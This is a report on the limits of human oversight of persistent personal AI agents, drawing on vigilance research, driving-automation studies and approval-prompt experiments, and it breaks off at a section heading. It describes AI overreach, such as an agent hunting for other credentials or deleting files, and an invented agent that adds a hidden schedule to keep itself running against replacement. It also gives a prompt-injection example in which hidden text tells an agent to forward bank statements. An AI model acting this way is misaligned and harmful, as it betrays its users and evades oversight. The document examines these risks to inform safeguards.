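# What oversight a single non-expert can realistically exercise over a persistent AI agent

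## What is a persistent agent, and what is its one overseer asked to do?

A persistent agent is an AI system that keeps its memory, goals and access to accounts between conversations, and acts without anyone prompting it each time. In 2026 several large companies began offering such agents to the general public, mostly as personal assistants that read email, manage a calendar, shop and pay. The user is usually also the overseer, who is expected to prevent, notice or correct the agent's mistakes. Often this person is a non-expert, meaning someone without professional training in software or security.

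An ordinary day with a personal agent might include the following tasks, which developers or users have described for different products. At seven in the morning, the agent goes through the user's email, calendar and files and reports what to deal with first, an example from Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*. In the school emails it finds a permission slip that is nearly due, an example for busy parents from Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). Later it calls two car dealerships at once, waits on hold and books a service. It then investigates a surprise electricity bill of $389 and traces it to a heat pump that came on at peak prices. Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports both of these examples from a Google vice president's household. In the afternoon the agent discovers that the user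 forgot to bill a client, prepares the invoice and waits for the user's approval before sending it. Riley's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this happening to an early tester of OpenAI's agent.

The user asked for the phone calls and the look at the bill. The morning report ran on a schedule set up earlier, and nobody asked for the invoice.

### How the agent works

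The agent is built around a language model, which can only read and write text. The software around the model offers it tools, such as searching the mailbox, opening a web page or sending a message. To use a tool, the model writes a request (a tool call). The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads, known as its context. The model then reads the longer context and writes the next call, repeating this loop until the job is finished. Because the model can affect the world only through tool calls, a person or another program can step in at each call and refuse it. A weakness of the loop is that whatever a tool brings back, including emails and web pages that strangers wrote, goes into the same context as the user's own instructions.

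An ordinary chatbot runs this loop when someone types, but a persistent agent can also run it on a schedule. On first setup, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, creates a job named "Proactive check" that runs the model every 30 minutes by default, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. The user sees a result only if the check finds something worth reporting. Google's agent can start at a set time or in response to an event. In one of Google's examples, it drafts a reply whenever the user's manager sends an email containing a task. With a trigger like that, someone other than the user determines when the agent runs.

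The model retains nothing from one run to the next, so the software stores notes and loads them back in. OpenClaw keeps its memory as plain text files on the user's machine, according to *OpenClaw*, an overview on a documentation site. Many agents also have a file, often called soul.md, that says how the agent should behave and what it must not do without asking. In *Your AI agent will run your errands*, MK puts this file "at the centre of every serious AI agent". Without connected accounts, the agent could do little good or harm. Riley reports that OpenAI's agents can reach more than 4,000 apps. When Google's agent works through the user's own Chrome browser, it can access every site the user has signed in to.

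A model can take in only a limited amount of context at once, and an agent that works for weeks will reach that limit. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the older part of the record and the software replaces the original with the summary. Summaries leave things out, and these can include the user's instructions. If the user wrote on Monday "don't delete anything until I've looked at it", and Thursday's summary records the task but omits the condition, the agent carries on as though the user had never set one. The user gets no sign of the change, because the instruction still appears in the chat. Compaction doesn't affect permissions that the software enforces outside the context, such as read-only access to a mailbox. Someone who has only ever chatted with the agent can easily miss the difference between telling it not to do something and making that action impossible.

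### The main products in late 2026

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a cheap rented server. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and the project moved to a foundation, MK reports. The foundation maintains the code and leaves each user to maintain their own installation. For a recent change to scheduled wake-ups, OpenClaw tells users to type a repair command, list all jobs including disabled ones, review the delivery settings because the old protection against duplicate messages is gone, and keep a verified backup from before the upgrade. That is a lot to ask of someone who has never opened a command line. The user in MK's article, who has OpenClaw summarise his Gmail and vacuum chosen rooms of his home, is an IT consultant. Even when the agent runs at home, the text of each request goes to the company that supplies the model, unless the user also runs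 the model locally.

Muse, which Meta released in the United States on September 8, runs on a virtual machine (a walled-off computer simulated in software) that Meta maintains in its cloud. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Meta pitches it to non-experts: "Anyone can use it out of the box, no technical experience required." According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, most of what people need is free, and subscriptions are $20 and $100 a month.

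OpenAI followed on September 29 with dots, which it maintains and began rolling out to ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers. Each agent has its own cloud computer, which the user can open at any time to see what is happening. With permission, the agent can also work on the user's laptop.

Google launched Gemini Spark in May and renamed it Tasks in October (Steele 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free*). Google maintains it and runs it in the cloud, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is closed, and it can also control the browser on the user's computer. On November 17, Woodward (2026), in *Put Gemini to work for you*, announced that it was now free in six countries, including the United States, Japan and India. Newsroom America estimates that the rollout makes it available to hundreds of millions of people. Until then, the typical overseer of a persistent agent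 had been a hobbyist or a paying subscriber, which is unlikely to remain the case. Competitors include Grok Bot, Microsoft Autopilot and Claude Duet, all launched between August and October according to *Gemini Spark*, a set of personal notes on these products.

With the hosted products, the company handles upgrades and backups, and the user has to trust it to do them well. The user still has to do the rest of the overseer's work.

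### Six jobs for one person

The overseer has six jobs: choosing what to connect to the agent, configuring it, approving its actions, watching it, stopping it and repairing what it has done.

Choosing comes first, when the user knows least about how the agent behaves. Muse, for example, lets users decide whether the agent may only read their mail or may also send it. Configuring means setting things in advance, such as schedules, spending caps and standing rules. A standing rule allows a whole class of actions, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. Axios reports that Muse users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time.

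Approving means answering approval prompts, where the user allows or refuses one proposed action before it runs. According to *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, Google's agent is meant to ask before it sends communications, modifies data, makes a purchase or submits a web form. Google also wants users to review the plan for a browsing task and check that the agent has correctly understood the request, the web page and their personal information. This takes much more than clicking yes, because users must compare what they meant with what the agent proposes and notice any difference.

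In Gemini, the user can check a panel that lists finished, current and planned steps and the files the agent read or changed. In Muse, the user can check a full record of past and planned actions. Gemini can run up to 15 tasks at the same time, and Google asks users to monitor a task regularly in case it needs their input.

Pressing Stop in the Chrome side panel ends the browsing but not the task. Gemini then tries to continue it, and may switch to a browser in the cloud or to another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different Stop button, in the agent's own text box. Google warns that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop an unintended action. If the user switches the whole agent off and then on again a week later, its paused schedules resume automatically.

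Users mostly have to undo an agent's changes by hand. In Gmail or Google Calendar, they follow a link in the agent's confirmation message and reverse the change themselves. Switching the agent off doesn't restore the files it altered. Users can't take back an email that someone has already read, and deletion can be just as permanent, as Summer Yue of Meta told a large audience after an OpenClaw agent deleted some of her data.

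A company spreads these jobs over several people. An administrator decides what the agent can reach and how to set it up, a second employee reviews large payments, and an incident team reads the logs and restores the backups. Vendors help as well. OpenAI is piloting agents that each get their own identity and credentials from an employer for a single defined job, such as processing invoices. Riley reports that OpenAI's engineers help customers define what each agent is responsible for. OpenAI (2026) markets another business product, Presence, by arguing that reliable agents require evaluations and deployment expertise as well as a model.

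The person at home has none of this, and their agent is harder to supervise. An invoice agent that opens personnel files is plainly out of place, but a personal agent has a plausible reason to open almost anything its user owns, so an odd action stands out less. The user also has no colleague to check their work and catch a mistaken approval.

### Four ways an agent comes to do harm

In March 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The article is about an agent for programmers, but the list applies to household agents with little change. The household examples below are invented.

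The first item on the list is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one incident Anthropic logged, an agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials without asking. At home, an agent renewing a magazine subscription might find that the saved card has expired, take a second card number from an old email and pay with that. An action beyond what the user asked for, even one meant to help, is called overreach. Anthropic notes that it is hard to spot because it looks like reasonable problem-solving.

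The agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect. For example, a user asks it to delete old events, and it deletes them from the whole family's shared calendar because it thought the calendar was only the user's.

In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content the agent reads to try to redirect it from the user's task. Google lists websites, emails, documents and multimedia as possible carriers, and notes that the agent may be able to read text that is invisible to the user. For example, a message that looks like a school newsletter could contain an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last three bank statements to an unfamiliar address. The attack works because the model receives the newsletter and the user's instructions in the same context and has to tell from the text alone which to obey.

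The remaining possibility is that the model is misaligned and pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent whose user plans to replace it might create an extra schedule to keep itself running and leave that out of its morning report. Anthropic wrote in March that it was not seeing this kind of misalignment in practice, though it tests every model for it before release.

Anthropic's answer in all four cases is to block the action, but the cases differ a great deal for a human overseer. Non-expert users can help against overreach and honest mistakes because they know things the agent doesn't, such as whether they meant that card or whose calendar it is. To use that knowledge, they must see the action in time and understand what it will do. They have no such advantage against hidden text, because the attack is designed to keep it out of their sight. A model that shaped its own reports to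 mislead would be worse still, because most of the user's information comes from those reports.

### Being in control, as a claim to test

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that harm will stay below a stated level. It requires somebody to set that level and produce evidence about the agent and the overseer together. If an agent attempts twenty dangerous actions in a year and its user refuses eighteen, the user's catch rate (the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer refuses) is 90%, and two actions go through. Most people would tolerate two emails to the wrong cousin, but not two transfers out of a savings account.

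Developers tend to describe the overseer as being in control. Google's help page for Spark puts the heading "You're in control" over a paragraph about the stop button. The same page calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk" and says that Google's safeguards do not guarantee protection. Google's *Task Assistance with Gemini*, an advertisement for a related feature on Pixel phones, promises that users remain "in complete control of every action". Google also tells users, in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, that they are responsible for the agent's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases.

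The claim is true in the narrow sense that the buttons exist and mostly do what the help pages describe. But a stop button reduces harm only if somebody presses it in time, and an approval prompt only if somebody reads it. A list of features can't show whether people do either, though usage data help a little. Anthropic reports that users of its programming agent accept 93% of approval prompts, and that over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The percentage alone is weak evidence of inattention, since a careful user would also accept nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. It doesn't show whether users are still reading when a rare harmful request arrives, or how they respond to it.

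## How much attention can one person give an agent that never stops?

Watching an agent is harder than answering its approval prompts, because no prompt alerts the user that there is something to judge. The user has to find any bad action in a log or a live view of the agent's screen while the agent keeps working. Watching is also the only check on much of what a persistent agent does. Google's list of actions that should trigger a prompt leaves out reading, and a standing rule can allow many other actions without one. Psychologists have studied watching since the Second World War, mostly using displays much simpler than an agent's log.

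### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British aircrews on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. Though well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised the clock test, published in 1948. People watched a pointer step round a dial and reported the rare occasions when it jumped two steps at once. Detections fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a research review concerned with tank crews. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Many later experiments also found it, with at least half of the loss coming in the first 15 minutes.

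Taken alone, the decrement is a fairly small problem for an agent's user. Only a tenth of detections are lost, Mackworth's subjects did better with breaks and shorter watches, and hardly anyone at home will watch an agent's log for two hours. Other results in the same review matter more here. People detect fewer signals when signals are rare or irregular and when harmless events go by quickly in between, and an agent's log is likely to have all of these features. Often observers can still tell a signal from a non-signal as well as before, but they become less willing to report one, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are.

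There is conflicting evidence on how well people can keep watching several things at once. In one experiment with three displays, performance declined from the first signal. In others, with between 6 and 36 sources, it barely declined over several hours, although people missed signals throughout. These results are weak evidence about how well one person could watch three agents.

Rarity also makes people miss more targets when they have to give an answer about every item. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners also show this low-prevalence effect, and drivers notice road hazards less when hazards become rare, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe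 trials*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but their detection rate was 27% for the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, showed that many misses go away if people can correct an answer they have just given. This suggests that after a long run of empty bags, people press "nothing there" before they have finished looking. If so, a minute to take back an approval would prevent many mistakes. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 members of the public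 with targets in either 10% or 50% of searches, and traced the misses mainly to wandering attention. A chance to take back an approval is of little use to someone who wasn't paying attention when they gave it.

Suppose a household agent takes 300 actions a day and attempts 20 dangerous ones a year (both numbers are invented). Then about one action in 5,500 is dangerous, roughly an eighth of the 0.15% threshold in the baggage game. The 27% doesn't carry over to agents, though. A screener knows what a gun looks like, but a payment may be wrong only because of what the user meant by a request last week. On the other hand, users know their own affairs and may notice an unfamiliar name on a bank transfer faster than a screener notices a shape in an X-ray. The experiments support the direction of the effect much better than any particular figure.

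### Trusting a machine that usually works

Unlike a baggage screener, who does the searching, an agent's user checks the work of a machine that is nearly always right. This can lead to automation complacency, the tendency to check a reliable system less than it needs. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

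People who own an agent normally have their attention elsewhere, because they hand over errands so that they can do something else. Complacency in this sense need not be laziness. Someone who stops watching an agent that has worked for months to go and pick up a child has made a sensible choice, and on nearly every day it does no harm.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and flight decks, drawing on existing research and examples of plant operation. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then usually to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and she thought people were badly placed to do either.

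Bainbridge, citing Mackworth, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. That claim is stronger than a 10% decline warrants. Her remedy, an automatic alarm, still makes sense for a system that runs all night, though she also asked who would notice if the alarm failed. Plants often made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A user can likewise open an agent's morning report without taking in its contents.

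Her deeper objection to monitoring was that if engineers install a computer because it decides faster than the operator and takes more into account, the operator can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People using a household agent can do even that for only some tasks. Most can check a restaurant booking, but someone who asks an agent to compare 40 insurance policies because they can't face reading them can't tell whether it chose well.

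A person taking over from an automated system needs an up-to-date picture of what it is doing, and that takes time to form. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on. An agent's user may get a notification at lunch about a task that began days earlier and have perhaps a minute to recall what it was for. Skills also fade without practice, so a person who hasn't prepared an invoice for a year is less likely to notice an error in one.

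Automation can also hide its own failures. A controller that keeps compensating for a fault leaves the readings looking normal until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Agents often do the opposite. In the incident Anthropic logged, the agent compensated for a login error by looking for other credentials. If it had succeeded, its user might have seen only a finished task.

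Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. The user has to pursue a goal, judge each step and foresee its consequences while the agent produces intermediate steps faster than anyone can read them. They also argue that prolonged use wears down the critical skills that oversight requires. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents concerns programmers, some of whom take an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Lasting loss of skill among household users is a plausible extrapolation. The loss of awareness needs less proof, since a user who was absent while the agent worked was never aware of what it was doing.

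### What happened when drivers became supervisors

Partly automated driving is the closest thing to a mass trial of untrained people supervising a machine alone. The car steers within its lane and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. More than half of the new models on sale in 2023 offered this feature. Much of the research on how drivers behave comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US body.

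Attention to an automated system drifts within weeks. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, people who had used Volvo's Pilot Assist for a month were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. A later study, described in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), followed 29 volunteers in three groups for four weeks each. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more with the system on than with it off. The last group, which had the newest software with updated attention reminders, was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. Its members were chosen because they often drove on highways, so the software may not have affected the figure.

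Cars that partly drive themselves try to keep the driver attentive by monitoring them. The 2020 Tesla Model 3 used a sensor in the steering wheel and flashed a reminder if it detected no turning force for a while. In a second experiment that IIHS reported, 14 people new to such systems drove a little over 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Around half of these came while the driver had a hand on the wheel, so a warning is a poor measure of inattention. Over the month, first reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while the rate at which they escalated to louder alarms fell by 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel to stop the alerts. Around the alerts, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before.

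Both samples are small, and distraction matters only if it leads to harm. Crash records are a better test, and IIHS (2024) found little evidence in them that partial automation prevents collisions. Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles, and adding Nissan's lane-centring system did not reduce claims further. In police records, Rogues with the full system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no such aids, compared with 54% fewer for those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch the system on. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with the system were also more likely to have decent headlights, which could account for some of the difference.

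None of these records show whether the system was on at the time of the crash, and the cars were between five and eleven years old. Newer data don't seem to have changed the institute's view. In June 2026, its senior vice president for vehicle research said of lane centring and adaptive cruise control, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology" (Motor1, *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*). The features that do reduce crashes mostly run in the background until an emergency, when they warn the driver or brake. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features*, a study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, found that the reductions compounded as the cars gained more of these features.

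Some lapses have killed people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2026) investigated two crashes from 2024 in which Fords running the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. It concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes, and called for standard performance requirements. The NTSB also found that the driver in the Philadelphia crash was impaired by alcohol and probably distracted by a phone, so that crash is weak evidence about how a sober, willing supervisor would perform. Still, a system sold to the public will sometimes be supervised by people who are impaired or not willing to pay attention.

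The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is examining whether Tesla's self-driving software can detect when its view is poor and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", as quoted by Strong in *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*. This is Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails. The agency had reports of nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In March 2026 it escalated its investigation of 3.2 million Teslas to the stage required before a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

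Giving drivers something to do may help. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers whose cars let them adjust the steering without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in tense situations. IIHS didn't observe what they actually did.

Automation can be safe without anyone in the seat to watch it, if the system is good enough. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The result applies only to those cars, and no household agent has a comparable record.

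### Where the comparison with driving fails

An agent can usually pause while its user thinks, whereas a driver may have only seconds to react and can't simply stop on a motorway. An unsent email does no harm while the user is in a meeting. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Being able to pause is the best reason to expect more of an agent's user than of a driver, but it helps only if the agent stops before it acts.

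In most other respects the driver has the easier job. Drivers already face the road and can easily recognise a stationary lorry, whereas a payment to the wrong plumber looks much like a payment to the right one. Drivers also tend to find out about a lapse quickly. A user may learn weeks later, or never, that the agent sent a document to the wrong person, and so gets little of the feedback that might make them more careful again.

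The biggest difference from overseeing an agent is that a driver is in the car for the whole trip. The IIHS studies measure how far attention wanders even then. Someone who checks an agent for ten minutes a day is absent for more than 99% of the time it could be working. Reminders like Tesla's would make little difference, and the user would probably dismiss with a quick tap any prompt asking whether they were still watching.

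### A daily time budget

The time a user needs to check every consequential action (one that sends, spends, changes or deletes something) is the number of those actions multiplied by the time spent on each. At 8 seconds a decision, a figure from a study by Yan, checking 300 actions a day takes 40 minutes. A user with ten minutes a day can check 75 of them.

Eight seconds is enough to read a recipient and a subject line, but comparing an invoice with the original order, or checking that the agent has understood a web page, could easily take a minute. The volumes below are illustrative.

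| Consequential actions a day | Time to check all at 8 seconds each | Time to check all at 60 seconds each | Share checked in 10 minutes (8 seconds / 60 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (one lightly used agent) | 4 minutes | 30 minutes | 100% / 33% |
| 300 (one busy agent) | 40 minutes | 5 hours | 25% / 3% |
| 900 (three busy agents) | 2 hours | 15 hours | 8% / 1% |
| 1,500 (five busy agents) | 3 hours 20 minutes | 25 hours | 5% / under 1% |

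The top row is plausible because many households may never come near 300 consequential actions a day. A person whose agent takes 30 could glance at every one in a few minutes. OpenClaw's default schedule provides a real number rather than an invented one, since a check every 30 minutes makes 48 runs a day. Spending 8 seconds on the result of each run would take over six minutes a day, before the user had looked at any single action or asked the agent to do anything.

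Users can save time by reviewing the most important actions more closely than the rest. If they spend 8 seconds on each of 270 actions and a full minute on each of the 30 most important, reviewing all 300 takes 66 minutes. That is far less than the five hours needed to give every action a minute, but still more than most people would spend on an assistant they got to save time.

The timing of the checks also matters. If 300 prompts were spread over 16 waking hours, the user would get one about every three minutes. If the user saves them for the evening, the agent must either leave its work unfinished all day or act first and show the user afterwards. The evening session would also last 40 minutes, and the calculation assumes that the last decision gets as much care as the first, although catch rates can fall over a session.

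How many dangerous actions a user can stop in ten minutes a day depends mostly on which actions they see. Suppose the busy agent proposes 20 dangerous actions a year and the user refuses 90% of the dangerous ones they check, which is generous given the evidence on rare targets. If the 75 actions checked each day are a random quarter of the agent's actions, the user will stop four or five of the 20. If a filter could reliably place 18 of the 20 among the actions shown, the user would stop about 16 in the same ten minutes a day.

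## Do people catch dangerous actions when they are asked to approve them?

The time budget above is based on the user catching 90% of dangerous actions. But in the largest direct test so far, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous actions they saw.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment rather than on their own projects, and answered approval prompts as they went. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt was changed, so approving it did no damage.

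Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the dangerous command. Those who saw it early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, on the same commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped 6 commands that auto mode allowed. The other two numbers in the table are calculated by subtraction.

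| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through, or about 5% (right-hand column). On these numbers, adding the human check to auto mode raises the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

Anthropic's testers had nothing of their own to lose, and older research suggests that this matters. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of browser security warnings. In one study, 57 people saw a warning while logging in to a bank's website. Overall, 53% continued past it, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have felt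 the same way. Even if their approval rate were reduced by a similar amount to account for this, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

The testers also had other advantages over ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, which gave them a reason to be careful, and they could read a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), which most non-experts can't. But expertise doesn't reliably protect people. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, who tend to be more technical, clicked through Firefox's phishing warnings 34.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios the technical experts did worse than everyone else. Plain language doesn't solve the problem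 either, since people without a software background still approved much of an agent's overreach in Yan's (2026) experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that one person in seven reads every prompt and the others read none, or that everyone reads about one prompt in seven. In the first case, a few households are well protected and most have no protection. In the second, every household is equally exposed. Researchers would need to test each person with several planted commands to distinguish between the two.

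The fall from 17% to 5% has a related weakness, because it compares different testers instead of following the same ones as they tired. Someone who has answered 50 prompts partway through a session may just be a person who clicks fast. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group or how it timed the swap.

Anthropic also sells auto mode, the alternative to asking people for approval. It published the results on August 7, a week before auto mode became the default for new sessions on several of its plans, and the article doesn't list the commands. The next day, Simon Willison, a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, responded in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepted that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also asked for independent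 confirmation of the article's separate claim that auto mode had stopped every attempted prompt injection.

The best independent support for the human result comes from an experiment that didn't involve an AI agent, which found that most people don't immediately notice when the text of a familiar dialog box changes. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed what it said. Only 14% noticed immediately, according to *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In a follow-up, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed to about a third. These numbers are close to Anthropic's only by coincidence, since the tasks were different.

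Data from real work supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

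Nobody has run the same test on people with a household agent, and the true figure for them could be well above or below 13.6%. The earlier calculation holds only if it is much higher. At 13.6%, a user who sees five of the year's 20 dangerous actions would stop fewer than one on average, rather than the four or five calculated earlier. If a filter showed them 18 of the 20, they would stop two or three instead of 16.

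### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

The approval rate for Claude Code rose from 93% in March 2026 to 97% by August. Anthropic takes the newer figure as a sign that many people click by reflex, which may well be true, but an approval rate can't show it.

Suppose that an agent shows 10,000 prompts and that 10 of them are dangerous. The table gives the results for four imaginary users.

| User | Harmless prompts refused | Dangerous prompts refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
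|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything, refuses only danger | 0 | 10 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything unread | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Reads everything, also fussy about methods | 290 | 10 | 97% | 100% |
| Fussy about methods, overlooks most dangers | 299 | 1 | 97% | 10% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the person who never reads differ by a tenth of a percentage point, and both are higher than the rate among Anthropic's real users. The two users with a 97% approval rate catch 100% and 10% of dangerous actions, so you can tell almost nothing from that rate about how many dangerous actions someone lets through. Planted commands are useful because only a test with known right answers can measure that.

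Users refuse 3% of prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, at least 29 of every 30 refusals concern something harmless. Presumably the agent had picked the wrong file or a clumsy method, or the user had changed their mind. To refuse for these reasons, people must be reading at least some of the prompts. The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% between March and August could mean that users grew more careless, or that newer models proposed fewer things worth refusing.

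Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before starting work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for individual permissions. The same users are clearly able to say no. But rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions either.

### Habit

Approval fatigue means that people scrutinize approval prompts less as the prompts repeat and nearly all of them prove harmless. This happens partly because the brain responds less to anything it has seen before. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, found that visual processing dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning and continued to fall after that.

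To follow the effect over longer periods, Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes on five days of one working week. Attention to warnings fell over the week and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week experiment, people heeded privacy warnings less and less as they installed apps on their own mobile devices. The decline starts almost at once, so a user who resolves to read every prompt has to work against it.

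This may be why the testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Developers who use such tools every day could have brought the habit with them. Fatigue during the session can explain the later fall to 5%, but not the low rate at the start.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring."

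The survey's participants were volunteers describing their own behaviour, which people tend to present favourably. Of these participants, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6%, even allowing for the different samples. Their accounts are more useful for explaining why attention lapses than for measuring how often. Most said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or when a request is unexpected (63.6%), so a dangerous action that looks routine would not prompt the extra care.

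Salerno and colleagues also warn designers against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some software tries to learn from a user's past answers which permissions to grant automatically. If the user was too tired to read the requests and approved them anyway, the software learns to approve similar requests automatically.

Many people respond to prompt fatigue by turning prompts off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have run it in a mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode without prompts. Any catch rate measured on prompts overstates these users' protection, because they never see most of what the agent does.

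*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports about coding agents and files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of them, an agent had done confirmed harm, and the others described a working attack or a flaw. Reports often had more than one cause. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, the software around the model to 218 and the model itself to 168.

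In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some had turned on "YOLO" ("you only live once") mode to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. One person turned off deletion protection in Cursor, a coding tool, so the agent could remove duplicate files, and it later deleted 90% of the project.

Among the cases where the outcome is known, the damage was unrecoverable in 40% and took the user substantial effort to repair in another 29%. We can't tell from public reports how often agents damage files or how often a prompt prevented it. A user who reads a prompt and refuses a bad deletion has nothing to complain about and probably doesn't post.

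### Prompts that leave out the consequence

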